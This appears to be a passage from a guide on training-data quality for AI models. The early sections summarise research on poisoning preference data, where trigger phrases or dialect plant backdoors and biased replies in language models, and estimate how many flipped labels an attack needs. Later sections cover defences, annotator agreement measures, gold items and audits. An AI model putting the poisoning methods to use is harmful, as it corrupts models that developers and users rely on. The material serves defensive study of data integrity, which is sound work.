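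Some models are much easier to poison than others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. In one test, they edited 3% of the data so that the preferred answer mentioned a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ended with a specific short sentence, the trigger. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b.

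Larger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect (a straight line when one axis is logarithmic), and conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. Given the spread between models, that is probably true of only some of them. The attack requires rewriting both prompts and answers, so an annotator who only picks the better answer couldn't carry it out.

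Annotators who write answers have more opportunity to do deliberate harm. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) tested the effect of adding prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with replies full of racist stereotypes, to a set of 4,000 ordinary examples. When the poisoned share was 1%, or about 40 examples, a small Llama model became markedly more toxic towards users of that dialect, while its replies to standard American English changed comparatively little. The dialect itself was the trigger, so the prompts contained no odd word for a reviewer to notice, but anyone who read the replies would have seen the problem.

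### The smallest number of flips that could work

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out a minimum for attacks on DPO that only flip existing labels. Their mathematics covers a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each feature.

In this model, every preference pair pulls the weights in some direction, and training stops where the pulls cancel out. Suppose the attacker wants the model to stop at a particular set of weights. At that point the honest data pulls away with some total strength *G*. Flipping one label changes the pull by at most 2*β*, where *β* is a setting of the training method, so the attacker needs at least

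*G* / (2*β*)

flips. If *G* is 40 and *β* is 0.1, that is 200. Because *G* adds up the pulls of all the pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs would roughly double the number of flips. This is one reason to think in shares rather than absolute numbers. Sometimes no set of flips reaches the target at all, because the attacker has only the existing pairs to work with.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new pairs instead. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the number of pairs the attacker needs grows in proportion to the original dataset. Nika and colleagues also find that DPO tends to keep the model closer to its starting point than training with a reward model does, and that this difference grows as the attacker's target gets further from that starting point.

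That seems to contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found DPO easier to poison. Both results may be right, because Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control all of the model's behaviour, while a trigger leaves most of it unchanged. The theory is therefore more reassuring about an annotator who wants to change the whole assistant than about one who wants a single payment to go through.

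### From public datasets to a laboratory

Most of these experiments probably overstate what one annotator could do to a commercial model. They used public datasets and fairly small models, and the most efficient attacks required access to all the data. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. The automatic checks and model ratings that developers now use alongside human comparisons should also reduce any one person's influence.

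Specialists may be an exception. If 300 of the developer's 50,000 preference pairs concern disputed card payments, and one expert labels half of them, that expert supplies only 0.3% of the data but 50% of what the assistant learns from people about the subject. Rando and Tramèr's attack on a single topic comes closest to this situation, but it still needed 3% of the whole dataset.

All of these researchers simulated the attacker. Neither their papers nor Martin and Mercer document a real annotator who poisoned a laboratory's model. We can infer little from this about how often it happens, because capable insiders hide what they do. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations mistake a lack of evidence of malicious insiders for evidence that they have no such insiders. A laboratory that caught one might also prefer not to publish it.

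### Outvoting a dishonest annotator

The simplest defence is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. Suppose a share *q* of annotators collude and always give the false label, while honest annotators never make mistakes. If one randomly chosen person labels an item, the label is false with probability *q*. If three do, the majority is false when exactly two of them collude, with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or when all three do, with probability *q*³. Together these come to

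3*q*² − 2*q*³.

| Annotators who collude | False with one label | False with a majority of three | False with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

Three labels cost three times as much as one, and they help most when there are few colluders. The developer could save money by using three labels only for sensitive subjects, such as fraud, and for a random sample of everything else.

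Random assignment also makes it much harder to falsify the most influential items. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controlled all 212 of the chosen pairs. If 5% of annotators colluded and the developer sent each pair to one random person, the colluders would receive about 11 of those 212. If the developer sent each pair to three random people and used the majority label, the colluders would control one or two. They could also falsify other pairs, but those would be more like randomly chosen pairs, and falsifying such small shares of those made no difference in the experiment.

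Honest annotators' mistakes help colluders. Suppose honest annotators get 10% of labels wrong, independently of one another. With no colluders, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 5% of annotators collude, this rises to 5.7%. The colluders add 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if honest annotators made no mistakes, because a single colluder needs only one honest mistake to win the vote.

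### When three votes aren't independent

The formula assumes that each label comes from a different, randomly chosen person. Shared and rented accounts break this assumption, because *q* is the share of accounts that the colluders control. Suppose there are 100 accounts, each item goes to three different ones, and honest people never err. A dishonest person with a single account has at most one of the three votes, so the majority is never false. If that person controls ten of the accounts, the majority is false for about 2.6% of items. Getting the three labels from different vendors would help, as long as the same person isn't working for all of them.

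Majority voting can make false labels more common if colluders are concentrated in one part of the work. Suppose five of 100 annotators collude, and all five belong to the eight-person team that labels Portuguese messages. A single random label from that team is false 62.5% of the time. If three team members vote on each message, 40 of the 56 possible groups contain at least two colluders, so the majority is false 71% of the time.

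Colluders may also be able to choose their items. Three friends can arrange to label the same ones if annotators take tasks from an open queue, and a saboteur who can skip tasks freely can keep skipping until the item they want comes up. The vendor shouldn't ban skipping, because honest annotators need to skip material they can't judge. But it can reassign skipped items at random and look for people who skip nearly everything except one subject.

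Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. In the dataset they used, the same annotator did both. Suppose 5% of annotators collude and plant the trigger in every prompt they write. If they also rank the answers, 5% of the data is poisoned. If a random second person ranks them, that person is also a colluder only 5% of the time, so the poisoned share falls to 0.25%.

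### Limits on one person's share

A cap on how much one person can label limits the damage from false labels even if nobody notices them. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' table, falsifying 0.1% of the pairs made no visible difference, even when the attacker chose them well. A cap at that level might make a lone saboteur harmless, although the result comes from only one model and one dataset. It would also require at least 1,000 annotators, which means more people to train and more who could leak the material. A cap of 1% would require only 100, and the developer could use other checks to make up for the looser limit.

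The cap should apply within each subject as well as overall. The card-payments expert in the earlier example would easily stay under an overall cap of 1%, but with a 20% cap within each subject, the developer would need at least four more experts. If those experts don't exist, the developer could have someone review a random sample of the only expert's work.

### Comparing annotators with their peers

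When several annotators label the same items, reviewers can also see who often disagrees with the majority. If 5% of annotators collude and honest people never err, a colluder who falsifies everything disagrees with the majority on about 90% of items, while an honest person does so on 0.25%, so the colluder would be caught quickly.

An annotator who falsifies only a few labels is much less likely to be caught. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the majority 20% of the time, and another annotator falsifies 20 of 1,000 labels. If the majority outvotes 80% of those false labels, that annotator's disagreement rate rises from 20% to 21.2%. An honest annotator's rate commonly varies by more than a point in either direction by chance, so the overall rate can't be used to identify the dishonest one.

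The pattern is clearer if all 20 false labels concern the same kind of payment. The annotator would then disagree with the majority on about 16 of those 20, compared with about four for an honest annotator. But a developer who doesn't know where to look has to search across hundreds of annotators and subjects, and some patterns like this will arise by chance. The developer could give the suspect's items from that subject to new annotators, without telling them why, and see whether the pattern remains.

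Even then, the labels don't prove bad faith. The annotator may have misread a rule or understood the payments better than everyone else. Errors that all benefit the same account are stronger evidence of bad faith than errors that cluster in one subject. The developer can hold back the doubtful labels while it investigates the cause.

### Testing the model and cleaning the data

A trusted held-out set can reveal damage that nobody spotted in the labels. It consists of test items labelled by a few vetted people, and other annotators can't see or change it. The developer tests each newly trained model on this set and looks for an unexpected drop in its score. A drop like the one in Shi and colleagues' safety score, from 92 to 83, would be easy to notice.

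A model with a backdoor would pass the same test. Rando and Tramèr's reward model kept its normal accuracy on ordinary prompts even when 10% of the training data was false. The held-out set would reveal the backdoor only if it contained the trigger, which the developer doesn't know. For a small model, such as the bank's fraud filter, the developer could instead retrain without a suspect's labels and see which payments the two versions treat differently. Retraining a large assistant would be far more expensive.

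Removing suspicious data automatically has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of examples that were hardest for the model to fit. The share of prompts on which the poisoned model wrote longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, and the share of harmful answers rose from about 10% to 12%. Some of the deleted examples had probably helped make the model safe.

Shi and colleagues did better by removing the 4% of pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety, which raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. But they did this on the original dataset, not one they had poisoned, so their method may be good at removing ordinary bad labels but unable to catch carefully falsified ones.

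### People who can change the rules

Majority voting does not protect against someone who can edit the guidelines. If a corrupt project manager adds a rule that transfers of $4,999 to existing customers are always legitimate, honest annotators will apply it and agree with one another. Changing the trusted answer to a gold item has a similar effect, because annotators who give the correct label then fail the test and may learn to give the false one.

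The usual safeguard is two-person approval. A proposed change to a guideline or gold item takes effect only after it is approved by a second person, who has a separate account and preferably a different manager. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, there is a one in 10,000 chance that both are. The risk is higher if they are friends or if one can fire the other.

The second approver can also be honest but inattentive, like the testers who clicked through dangerous commands. The request should show the old and new wording of the rule side by side, with a few real items whose labels would change. An approver who sees that 14 payments to the same account would switch from "possible fraud" to "legitimate" has something specific to question. In most projects, rule changes are rare enough that the approver can spend ten minutes on each.

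Colleagues may notice what these controls miss. Martin and Mercer's list of protective measures includes confidential channels for reporting concerns about someone who is behaving unusually. For outsourced annotation, such a channel should reach the laboratory directly, because the person behind the false labels may be a manager at the vendor. It should also be open to annotators who are under pressure themselves. Someone threatened by a gang is more likely to come forward if they don't automatically lose their job for reporting it.

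## Measuring agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent annotators give the same label. To spot an annotator who disagrees too much, a developer has to know how much honest annotators disagree. Someone who departs from the majority on 20% of payments stands out if colleagues do so on 5%, but not if the rules are vague and everyone does so about as often. Dataset creators also cite agreement as evidence that their labels are good, although annotators can agree and all be wrong.

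### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that annotators would agree on some items by chance, even without reading them. Two annotators who toss a coin between "safe" and "unsafe" agree half the time. If each calls a random 90% of items safe, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that almost all experts consider percent agreement flawed for this reason but disagree about how to estimate chance agreement.

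The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, from 1960. It applies when the same two annotators have sorted every item into categories:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*).

*Po* is the share of items the annotators agreed on. *Pe* is the share they would be expected to agree on if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions that annotator actually used. The numerator, *Po* − *Pe*, is how much they improved on chance, and the denominator, 1 − *Pe*, is the most they could have improved on it. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

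Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *Do* / *De*.

*Do* is the average disagreement between the labels different annotators gave the same item. *De* is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. With plain categories, a pair of labels counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. With an ordered scale, the developer can use the squared distance between the labels, so a 1 paired with a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 paired with a 2.

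The right measure depends mostly on who labelled what. The common cases below come from the guide for language data in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026).

| Labels | Measure |
|---|---|
| Categories, two annotators who both label everything | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, three or more annotators, equal number of labels per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered scale, two annotators who both label everything | Weighted kappa |
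| Categories or an ordered scale, with labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores on a continuous scale | Intraclass correlation |

Fleiss' kappa works much like Cohen's, but averages over pairs of annotators and estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when labels are close. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute, because if one annotator always scores items 20 points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match.

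In an outsourced project, 200 people may each label a different part of the data, with two labels on some items and three on others. Alpha can use all of these labels, but with either kappa the developer would have to discard some.

### Why 95% agreement can give a kappa of 0.26 or 0.90

Suppose two of the bank's reviewers independently judge 1,000 of the assistant's answers. The answers come from ordinary customer traffic, so few are unsafe.

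| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safe | 940 | 25 | 965 |
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers, so *Po* is 0.95. Each calls 96.5% of answers safe, so *Pe* is 0.965² + 0.035², or about 0.932. Random labelling in these proportions would produce about 932 agreements. The reviewers agree on 18 more than that, out of a possible 68, which gives a kappa of 0.26. For alpha, *Do* is 0.05 and *De* is about 0.068, which also gives 0.26.

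Now suppose the reviewers judge 1,000 answers from a balanced test set. They agree on "safe" 475 times and on "unsafe" 475 times, and their 50 disagreements again split 25 each way. Agreement is still 95%, but random labelling would produce only 500 agreements. The reviewers agreed on 450 of the remaining 500, so kappa and alpha are both 0.90.

Almost all the agreement in customer traffic is on answers both reviewers called safe, and a reviewer could achieve that by clicking "safe" every time. When reviewer A called an answer in customer traffic unsafe, reviewer B agreed in only 10 of 35 cases (29%). On the balanced set, B agreed in 475 of 500 such cases (95%).

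Some statisticians see the low kappa as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1, from 2001, replaces the estimate of chance. Roughly, it assumes that annotators guess on only some items, that a guess is equally likely to be either label, and that they guess less often when one label dominates. If *q* is the share of all labels that are "unsafe", chance agreement between two labels is

2*q*(1 − *q*).

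In customer traffic, *q* is 0.035, so chance agreement is 0.068 for AC1, compared with 0.932 for kappa. AC1 is then (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95. On the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5 under both methods, so AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa.

Medical researchers sometimes prefer AC1 for rare conditions. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV in a Dutch Secure Youth Care Sample*, a study of risk assessment, used Gwet's coefficient because kappa and alpha tend to understate agreement when an outcome is very rare or very common. But AC1 can be high even when reviewers haven't read the answers. If each of the bank's reviewers had marked 35 answers unsafe at random, they would agree on 93.2% of answers on average. Their kappa would be about 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.93.

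Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. Two reviewers might each catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, with independent mistakes. Their kappa would be about 0.78 if half the answers were unsafe and 0.27 if 1% were, even though they are equally good in both cases. Their AC1 would also change, from 0.78 to 0.96. As with the share of rejections that are correct, teams can compare these figures only across queues with similar base rates.

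A safety team should publish the four counts, the 29% agreement on unsafe answers, and kappa or alpha, rather than lead with the 95% agreement and the AC1 of 0.95, which mostly reflect answers that neither reviewer called unsafe. The counts also show whether one reviewer is stricter. If A had called 60 answers unsafe, and B only 10 of those and no others, agreement would still be 95%, with an alpha of 0.26 and a kappa of 0.27. None of these figures would show that A had called six times as many answers unsafe as B. To check whether the reviewers apply the rules the same way, the team could also give them a sample with more unsafe answers and report the proportion of safe and unsafe answers in it.

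The kappa also needs a confidence interval. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.40 for customer traffic and from 0.87 to 0.93 for the balanced set. Both samples contain 1,000 answers, but only 60 of those from customer traffic received an "unsafe" label from any annotator.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers interpret kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, a kappa of 0.26 is "fair". Krippendorff is stricter. In 2004, he treated an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. He later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and said that 0.9 would be better.

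Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe these boundaries as arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, and add that Landis and Koch had only two-category labels in mind. The scales also contradict one another. A value of 0.78 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "excellent" on a scale by Banerjee and colleagues, and good enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. A cut-off of around 0.8 has some practical support. Artstein and Poesio, who wrote a standard review of agreement measures, found that it worked well in their experience and that datasets below it tended to be unreliable. Their experience was with particular kinds of language data, so the cut-off may not apply to data on harmful answers or fraud.

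The scales mean even less when researchers apply them to another coefficient. *The skill qualification system for portal hypertension in Japan* applied Landis and Koch's bands to AC1. On that scale, the bank's reviewers would have "almost perfect" agreement in customer traffic by AC1 and "fair" agreement by kappa, from the same 1,000 pairs of labels.

It can help to translate a threshold into mistakes. If half the items belong to each of two categories, and each annotator independently gets a share *e* of both categories wrong, then

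κ = (1 − 2*e*)².

A kappa of 0.8 then means that each annotator mislabels about 5% of items, and a kappa of 0.667 means about 9%. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what the labels are for. The bank might tolerate it in messages sorted by topic but not in the answer key of a safety test. Klie and colleagues advise setting the target before the work starts, based on a pilot with experts or on similar earlier projects.

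### How dataset papers report agreement

Klie and colleagues also studied what researchers do in practice by collecting 591 papers that introduced text datasets at major language-processing venues. They found that 298 of these used human annotators. Measuring agreement was the most common quality check, but only 156 of the 298 papers (52%) did it.

Many of the papers that measured agreement did little to help readers interpret it. About half the time, they stated a value without interpreting it. Others described it in their own words, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Only 5% compared their result with earlier studies. About 11% of these papers used percent agreement alone, some used Cohen's kappa with more than two labels per item, and seven used a correlation. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals.

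Small samples made this worse. Of 288 agreement values, 91 were based on a subset of the data, and about half of those subsets contained 200 items or fewer. If the bank's reviewers had judged 200 answers from customer traffic, in the same proportions, they would have agreed on only two unsafe ones. The confidence interval for kappa would run from about zero to nearly 0.6. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items, which is enough to measure a kappa of 0.8 to within about 0.05 if the labels are fairly balanced. Because unsafe answers were rare, the bank's margin was 0.14 even with 1,000 answers.

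Most of the alpha values in the survey were below 0.667, too low by Krippendorff's standard even for tentative conclusions. This may mean that many of the labels were poor, or that many of the tasks had no single right answer.

The survey probably makes academic datasets up to 2022 look better than they are, because it draws on popular ones from selective venues. It can't show how AI laboratories check the data they buy, most of which they never publish. Klie also labelled all the papers himself, so the survey has no agreement figure. He went through them several times to correct mistakes, but a second reader might have classified some differently.

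### Agreeing on the wrong label

James distinguishes reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently, from validity, meaning that the labels capture what they are supposed to. Agreement measures only reliability. Suppose the bank's guidelines don't cover answers that explain how to get around an identity check, and both reviewers pass every such answer. Each of these errors counts as an agreement.

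Copied answers can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Two annotators who independently get 20% of a balanced set wrong agree on 68% of items, for a kappa of 0.36. If they both paste in the same chatbot's answers on half of the items, and the chatbot is also wrong 20% of the time, their agreement rises to 84% and their kappa to 0.68. That moves them from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, although a fifth of each annotator's labels are still wrong. Pre-filled labels that nobody corrects have the same effect, and colluding annotators can produce it on purpose.

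Managers can also raise agreement by accident. A rule such as "flag every message containing the word *transfer*" is easy to apply consistently but nearly useless for finding fraud. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can inflate agreement, and that similar experts may agree because they share a bias. If a vendor pays bonuses for agreement, annotators have a reason to choose the label they expect their colleagues to choose, even when they think it is wrong.

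Low agreement between annotators is stronger evidence of a problem than high agreement is of correct labels. If kappa is near zero on a clear factual question, something is wrong with the instructions, the annotators or the measure. Even with a kappa of 0.9, the developer needs gold items or an expert's check to find out whether the labels are right.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

A customer writes, "I'll be at your branch tomorrow, and somebody is going to answer for this." One annotator labels the message a complaint and another labels it a threat. One of them may simply have made an error by misreading it. But the disagreement may not be just an annotator's error, because the guidelines may not define a threat, the message may be ambiguous, or the two may have different ideas about how much anger is normal.

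These causes need different remedies. If annotators disagree about many messages of this kind, the developer should check the rule before blaming anyone. If the rule is clear but the message is ambiguous, more annotators can show how opinion divides, which may be useful in itself. For example, a bank that learns that half of its annotators see a threat might send the message to a person instead of letting the assistant reply.

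Training a reward model can preserve disagreement between annotators if the developer keeps every label. Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B. In the usual reward-model formula, A has a 70% chance of being preferred if it scores about 0.85 points higher than B (the natural logarithm of 7/3). Training on all ten labels moves the scores towards that modest gap. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training treats A as certain to win and keeps pushing the scores for that pair further apart.

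*PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of people's judgements about harm, deliberately records disagreement. Its American annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be. Predictions tailored to the individual annotator were much more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. That would be hard to explain if the disagreements were all random slips, because knowing who the annotator is wouldn't help predict a random slip. The benchmark covers only requests in English, not models' replies, so it can't show how much people disagree about those replies.

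Showing annotators the same items twice is a simple way to tell a difference of opinion from carelessness. If annotators repeat their own answers 95% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, they probably hold different views or read the rule differently. If both figures are around 65%, much of the disagreement is probably noise, and personalising a model to each annotator would fit it to that noise.

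Some disputes between annotators have a right answer, such as whether the assistant quoted the correct overdraft fee. A developer who keeps both labels in such a case, out of respect for different perspectives, leaves an error in the data. Klie and colleagues point out that a wrong label is often easy to recognise even when more than one label could be right.

### Agreement on preference pairs

Annotators often disagree about preference pairs because they have to weigh several qualities at once. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to choose the better answer or neither, with two annotators for each pair.

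The two annotators made the same choice on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Random choices in the same proportions would have matched on about 36%. Outright conflicts, in which one annotator chose A and the other B, made up only 19%. In the other disagreements, one annotator had no preference.

The same people also rated each answer separately on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 54% (with a kappa of 0.38), similar to their agreement when comparing answers, although developers often assume that comparing two answers is easier than rating them one at a time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each person's ratings into preferences, these preferences matched that person's direct choices only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

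Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on how the developer asks the question than on the pair itself. This may be right, but they didn't have anyone repeat the task in the same format. Some people may have changed their minds between sessions, or chosen almost at random between answers they found equally good. That would also make different pairs look difficult each time.

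The 59% is a useful reference point, but probably low for a professional project. The annotators had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions, so each decided what "quality" meant. A developer could raise the figure by writing clearer rules or by deleting the pairs that caused the most disagreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev deleted those pairs, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. That increase is weak evidence about the remaining labels, because removing the worst disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

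### Whether annotators have a preference to measure

In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on public opinion research to argue that developers should first ask whether annotators have preferences at all. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no settled opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a view only when asked, so their answer depends on the wording or on whatever comes to mind first.

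In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, one annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. Since they selected only cases with a large difference, the sample doesn't show how common such cases are. Their estimates of how often ratings of near-identical content conflict range from 20% in the main analysis of PRISM to 55% in an appendix.

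The *PluriHarms* data had a similar problem. They included three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two harm ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons, but differed by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. These results are good evidence that some ratings are unstable, although they depend on the researchers' judgment of which requests were equivalent.

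The paper's main claim is that, for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of whether the request was harmful. If so, a laboratory's choice of annotators could determine what its model refuses to do. But this figure is much weaker evidence than the repeated ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and called an annotator inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, relative to random sets of requests rated by the same person. This doesn't measure whether annotators changed their minds. Someone who gives 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, even if they would repeat both ratings exactly a month later. Someone who gives 95 to both looks consistent, which could help to explain why the "consistent" annotators rated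 requests as more harmful on average. The paper treats this difference as evidence that inconsistency biases the results.

The comparison also needed a control group of randomly chosen halves, because without one nobody can tell how many of the reversals came from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median, so they removed half of them, not just a few unreliable ones. Removing any half will reverse some close decisions. If 52 out of 100 annotators call a request harmful, there is about a 28% chance that most of a random 50 of the 100 will say it isn't. *PluriHarms* set out to include contested requests, so close decisions may be common.

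The numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the appendix, simulated groups of five annotators reversed the majority label for 17 requests when drawn only from the consistent half, and for 11 when drawn only from the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 requests, or the combined count of 28 out of about 150. The paper doesn't show the calculation. If the figure combines both counts, it includes reversals that came from removing the consistent annotators, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed only about 11% of the labels. The paper also reports that filtering shifts the average rating by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

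Even if the 18.6% figure is correct, it applies to ratings of how harmful a request is, not to choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has shown that filtering by their measure improves a reward model. They argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by screening applicants for them.

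Their practical advice is sounder than the headline figure. They suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Unlike the variation within a theme, these repeats would directly measure how often annotators change their answers, but they would not reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time.

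## Measuring whether labels are correct

To find a mistake that an annotator makes consistently, a developer has to compare the labels with answers it has good reason to trust. It can hide items with trusted answers, called gold items, among the annotator's work, or ask an expert to check a sample of finished labels. Both take expert time, so developers also use statistical methods to look for errors in the labels.

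### Gold items

Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes how a small team used gold items to check three annotators. The annotators transcribed and translated calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and noted facts such as the diseases callers mentioned. Each batch of 30 recordings contained 27 new ones and three gold items, which were calls that doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator had already annotated. The annotators couldn't tell which were which. Software scored their work on the gold items against the trusted answers, while a reviewer checked their work on the new recordings and either accepted it or sent it back with comments.

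Labels can be hard to score because two good translations of a sentence, for example, may share almost no words. Khan's team scored transcripts by how many characters someone would have to change to correct them, translations with a model that compares meaning, and extracted facts field by field. The pass marks, which Khan calls educated guesses, were 85% for transcripts and 90% for translations and extracted facts.

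The team also saved a fixed copy of the trusted answer whenever a gold recording entered an annotator's batch. Otherwise, a doctor's later edit to the answer would have changed scores that annotators had already received. The saved answer may still be wrong, however, and then the fair thing is to rescore everyone who lost marks for disagreeing with it.

Experts are expensive, so some teams create new gold items from the annotators' own answers. *Quality Control Features*, part of the manual for the free annotation program Potato, describes a setting that makes an item gold once three people have given the same answer. This is safe for easy items. If each person independently has a 90% chance of getting a yes-or-no item right, three who agree will be wrong about once in 730 times. But if 60% of annotators get a tricky item wrong, three who agree will be wrong 77% of the time, and the software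 will then mark down people who answer correctly. The program doesn't count automated raters towards the three, because tools that share a reference database make the same mistakes.

### What 40 gold items can show

An annotator who gets 38 of 40 gold items right has a score of 95%, but their true accuracy could be quite different. The simplest way to calculate the uncertainty gives a range from 88% to 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If *p* is the score, *n* the number of gold items and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

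(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

An annotator who labels 38 of 40 items correctly scores 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83.5% to 98.6%. A colleague who gets 34 right scores 85%, with an interval from about 71% to 93%. The intervals overlap a good deal, even though the colleague looks clearly worse. If both had a true accuracy of 90%, their scores would still differ by four or more items about one time in five.

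Chance can produce misleadingly high and low gold scores, especially when a large workforce is ranked. If 200 annotators are all right 90% of the time and each does 40 gold items, about eight will score 80% or less by chance, and about 16 will get at least 39 right. A vendor that fires the bottom eight and promotes the top 16 will be choosing by luck among equally accurate annotators.

More gold items would help, but they take time to collect. In Potato's example settings, one item in 20 is gold, so an annotator has to label 800 items to complete 40 gold ones. Four hundred gold items would be plenty to distinguish an annotator who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time, but completing them would mean labeling 8,000 items. The same settings flag anyone who scores below 70% on their first ten gold items. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of falling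 below that mark, and one who is right only 60% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. A low score on ten items is therefore better used to prompt a review of someone's work than to suspend them.

The mix of gold items matters as well as the number. If the bank draws 40 gold payments at random and 1% of payments are fraudulent, most annotators will see no fraud. The bank should include more fraudulent payments and score fraudulent and legitimate items separately. With 20 of each, an annotator who catches 19 of the 20 frauds has a catch rate somewhere between 76% and 99%.

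### How gold items leak and wear out

Gold items are expensive, so vendors want to reuse them, but reuse helps annotators identify them. In a project like Khan's, each new recording goes to a single annotator, so two annotators who compared their batches could guess that any recording in both was a gold item. In a large project, people can share lists of suspected gold items in the same kind of online groups where they trade accounts.

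Annotators who recognise gold items can label those carefully and rush the rest. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, but recognises half of the gold items and looks up the answers. Their gold score will be about 90%. The vendor can check for this by adding new gold items and comparing scores on the old and new ones. If a whole group of annotators does much better on the old ones, the answers have probably leaked.

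Gold items can also go out of date without leaking, either because models learn to answer them or because the correct answer changes. When the bank changes its fee rules, the trusted answer about a fee may become wrong, and annotators who have read the new rules will fail the test. The manual for Potato describes a report that shows which gold items annotators miss most often. If the best annotators keep failing the same item, the vendor should check the answer key before blaming them.

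### Random audits

Gold items measure how well annotators label the test items. To estimate how many of the finished labels are wrong, the developer can pick labeled items at random and have an expert label them again. Annotators can't prepare for this check because the developer picks the items after the labeling is finished.

Suppose the expert checks 300 labels and finds no errors. If a share *e* of all labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is about

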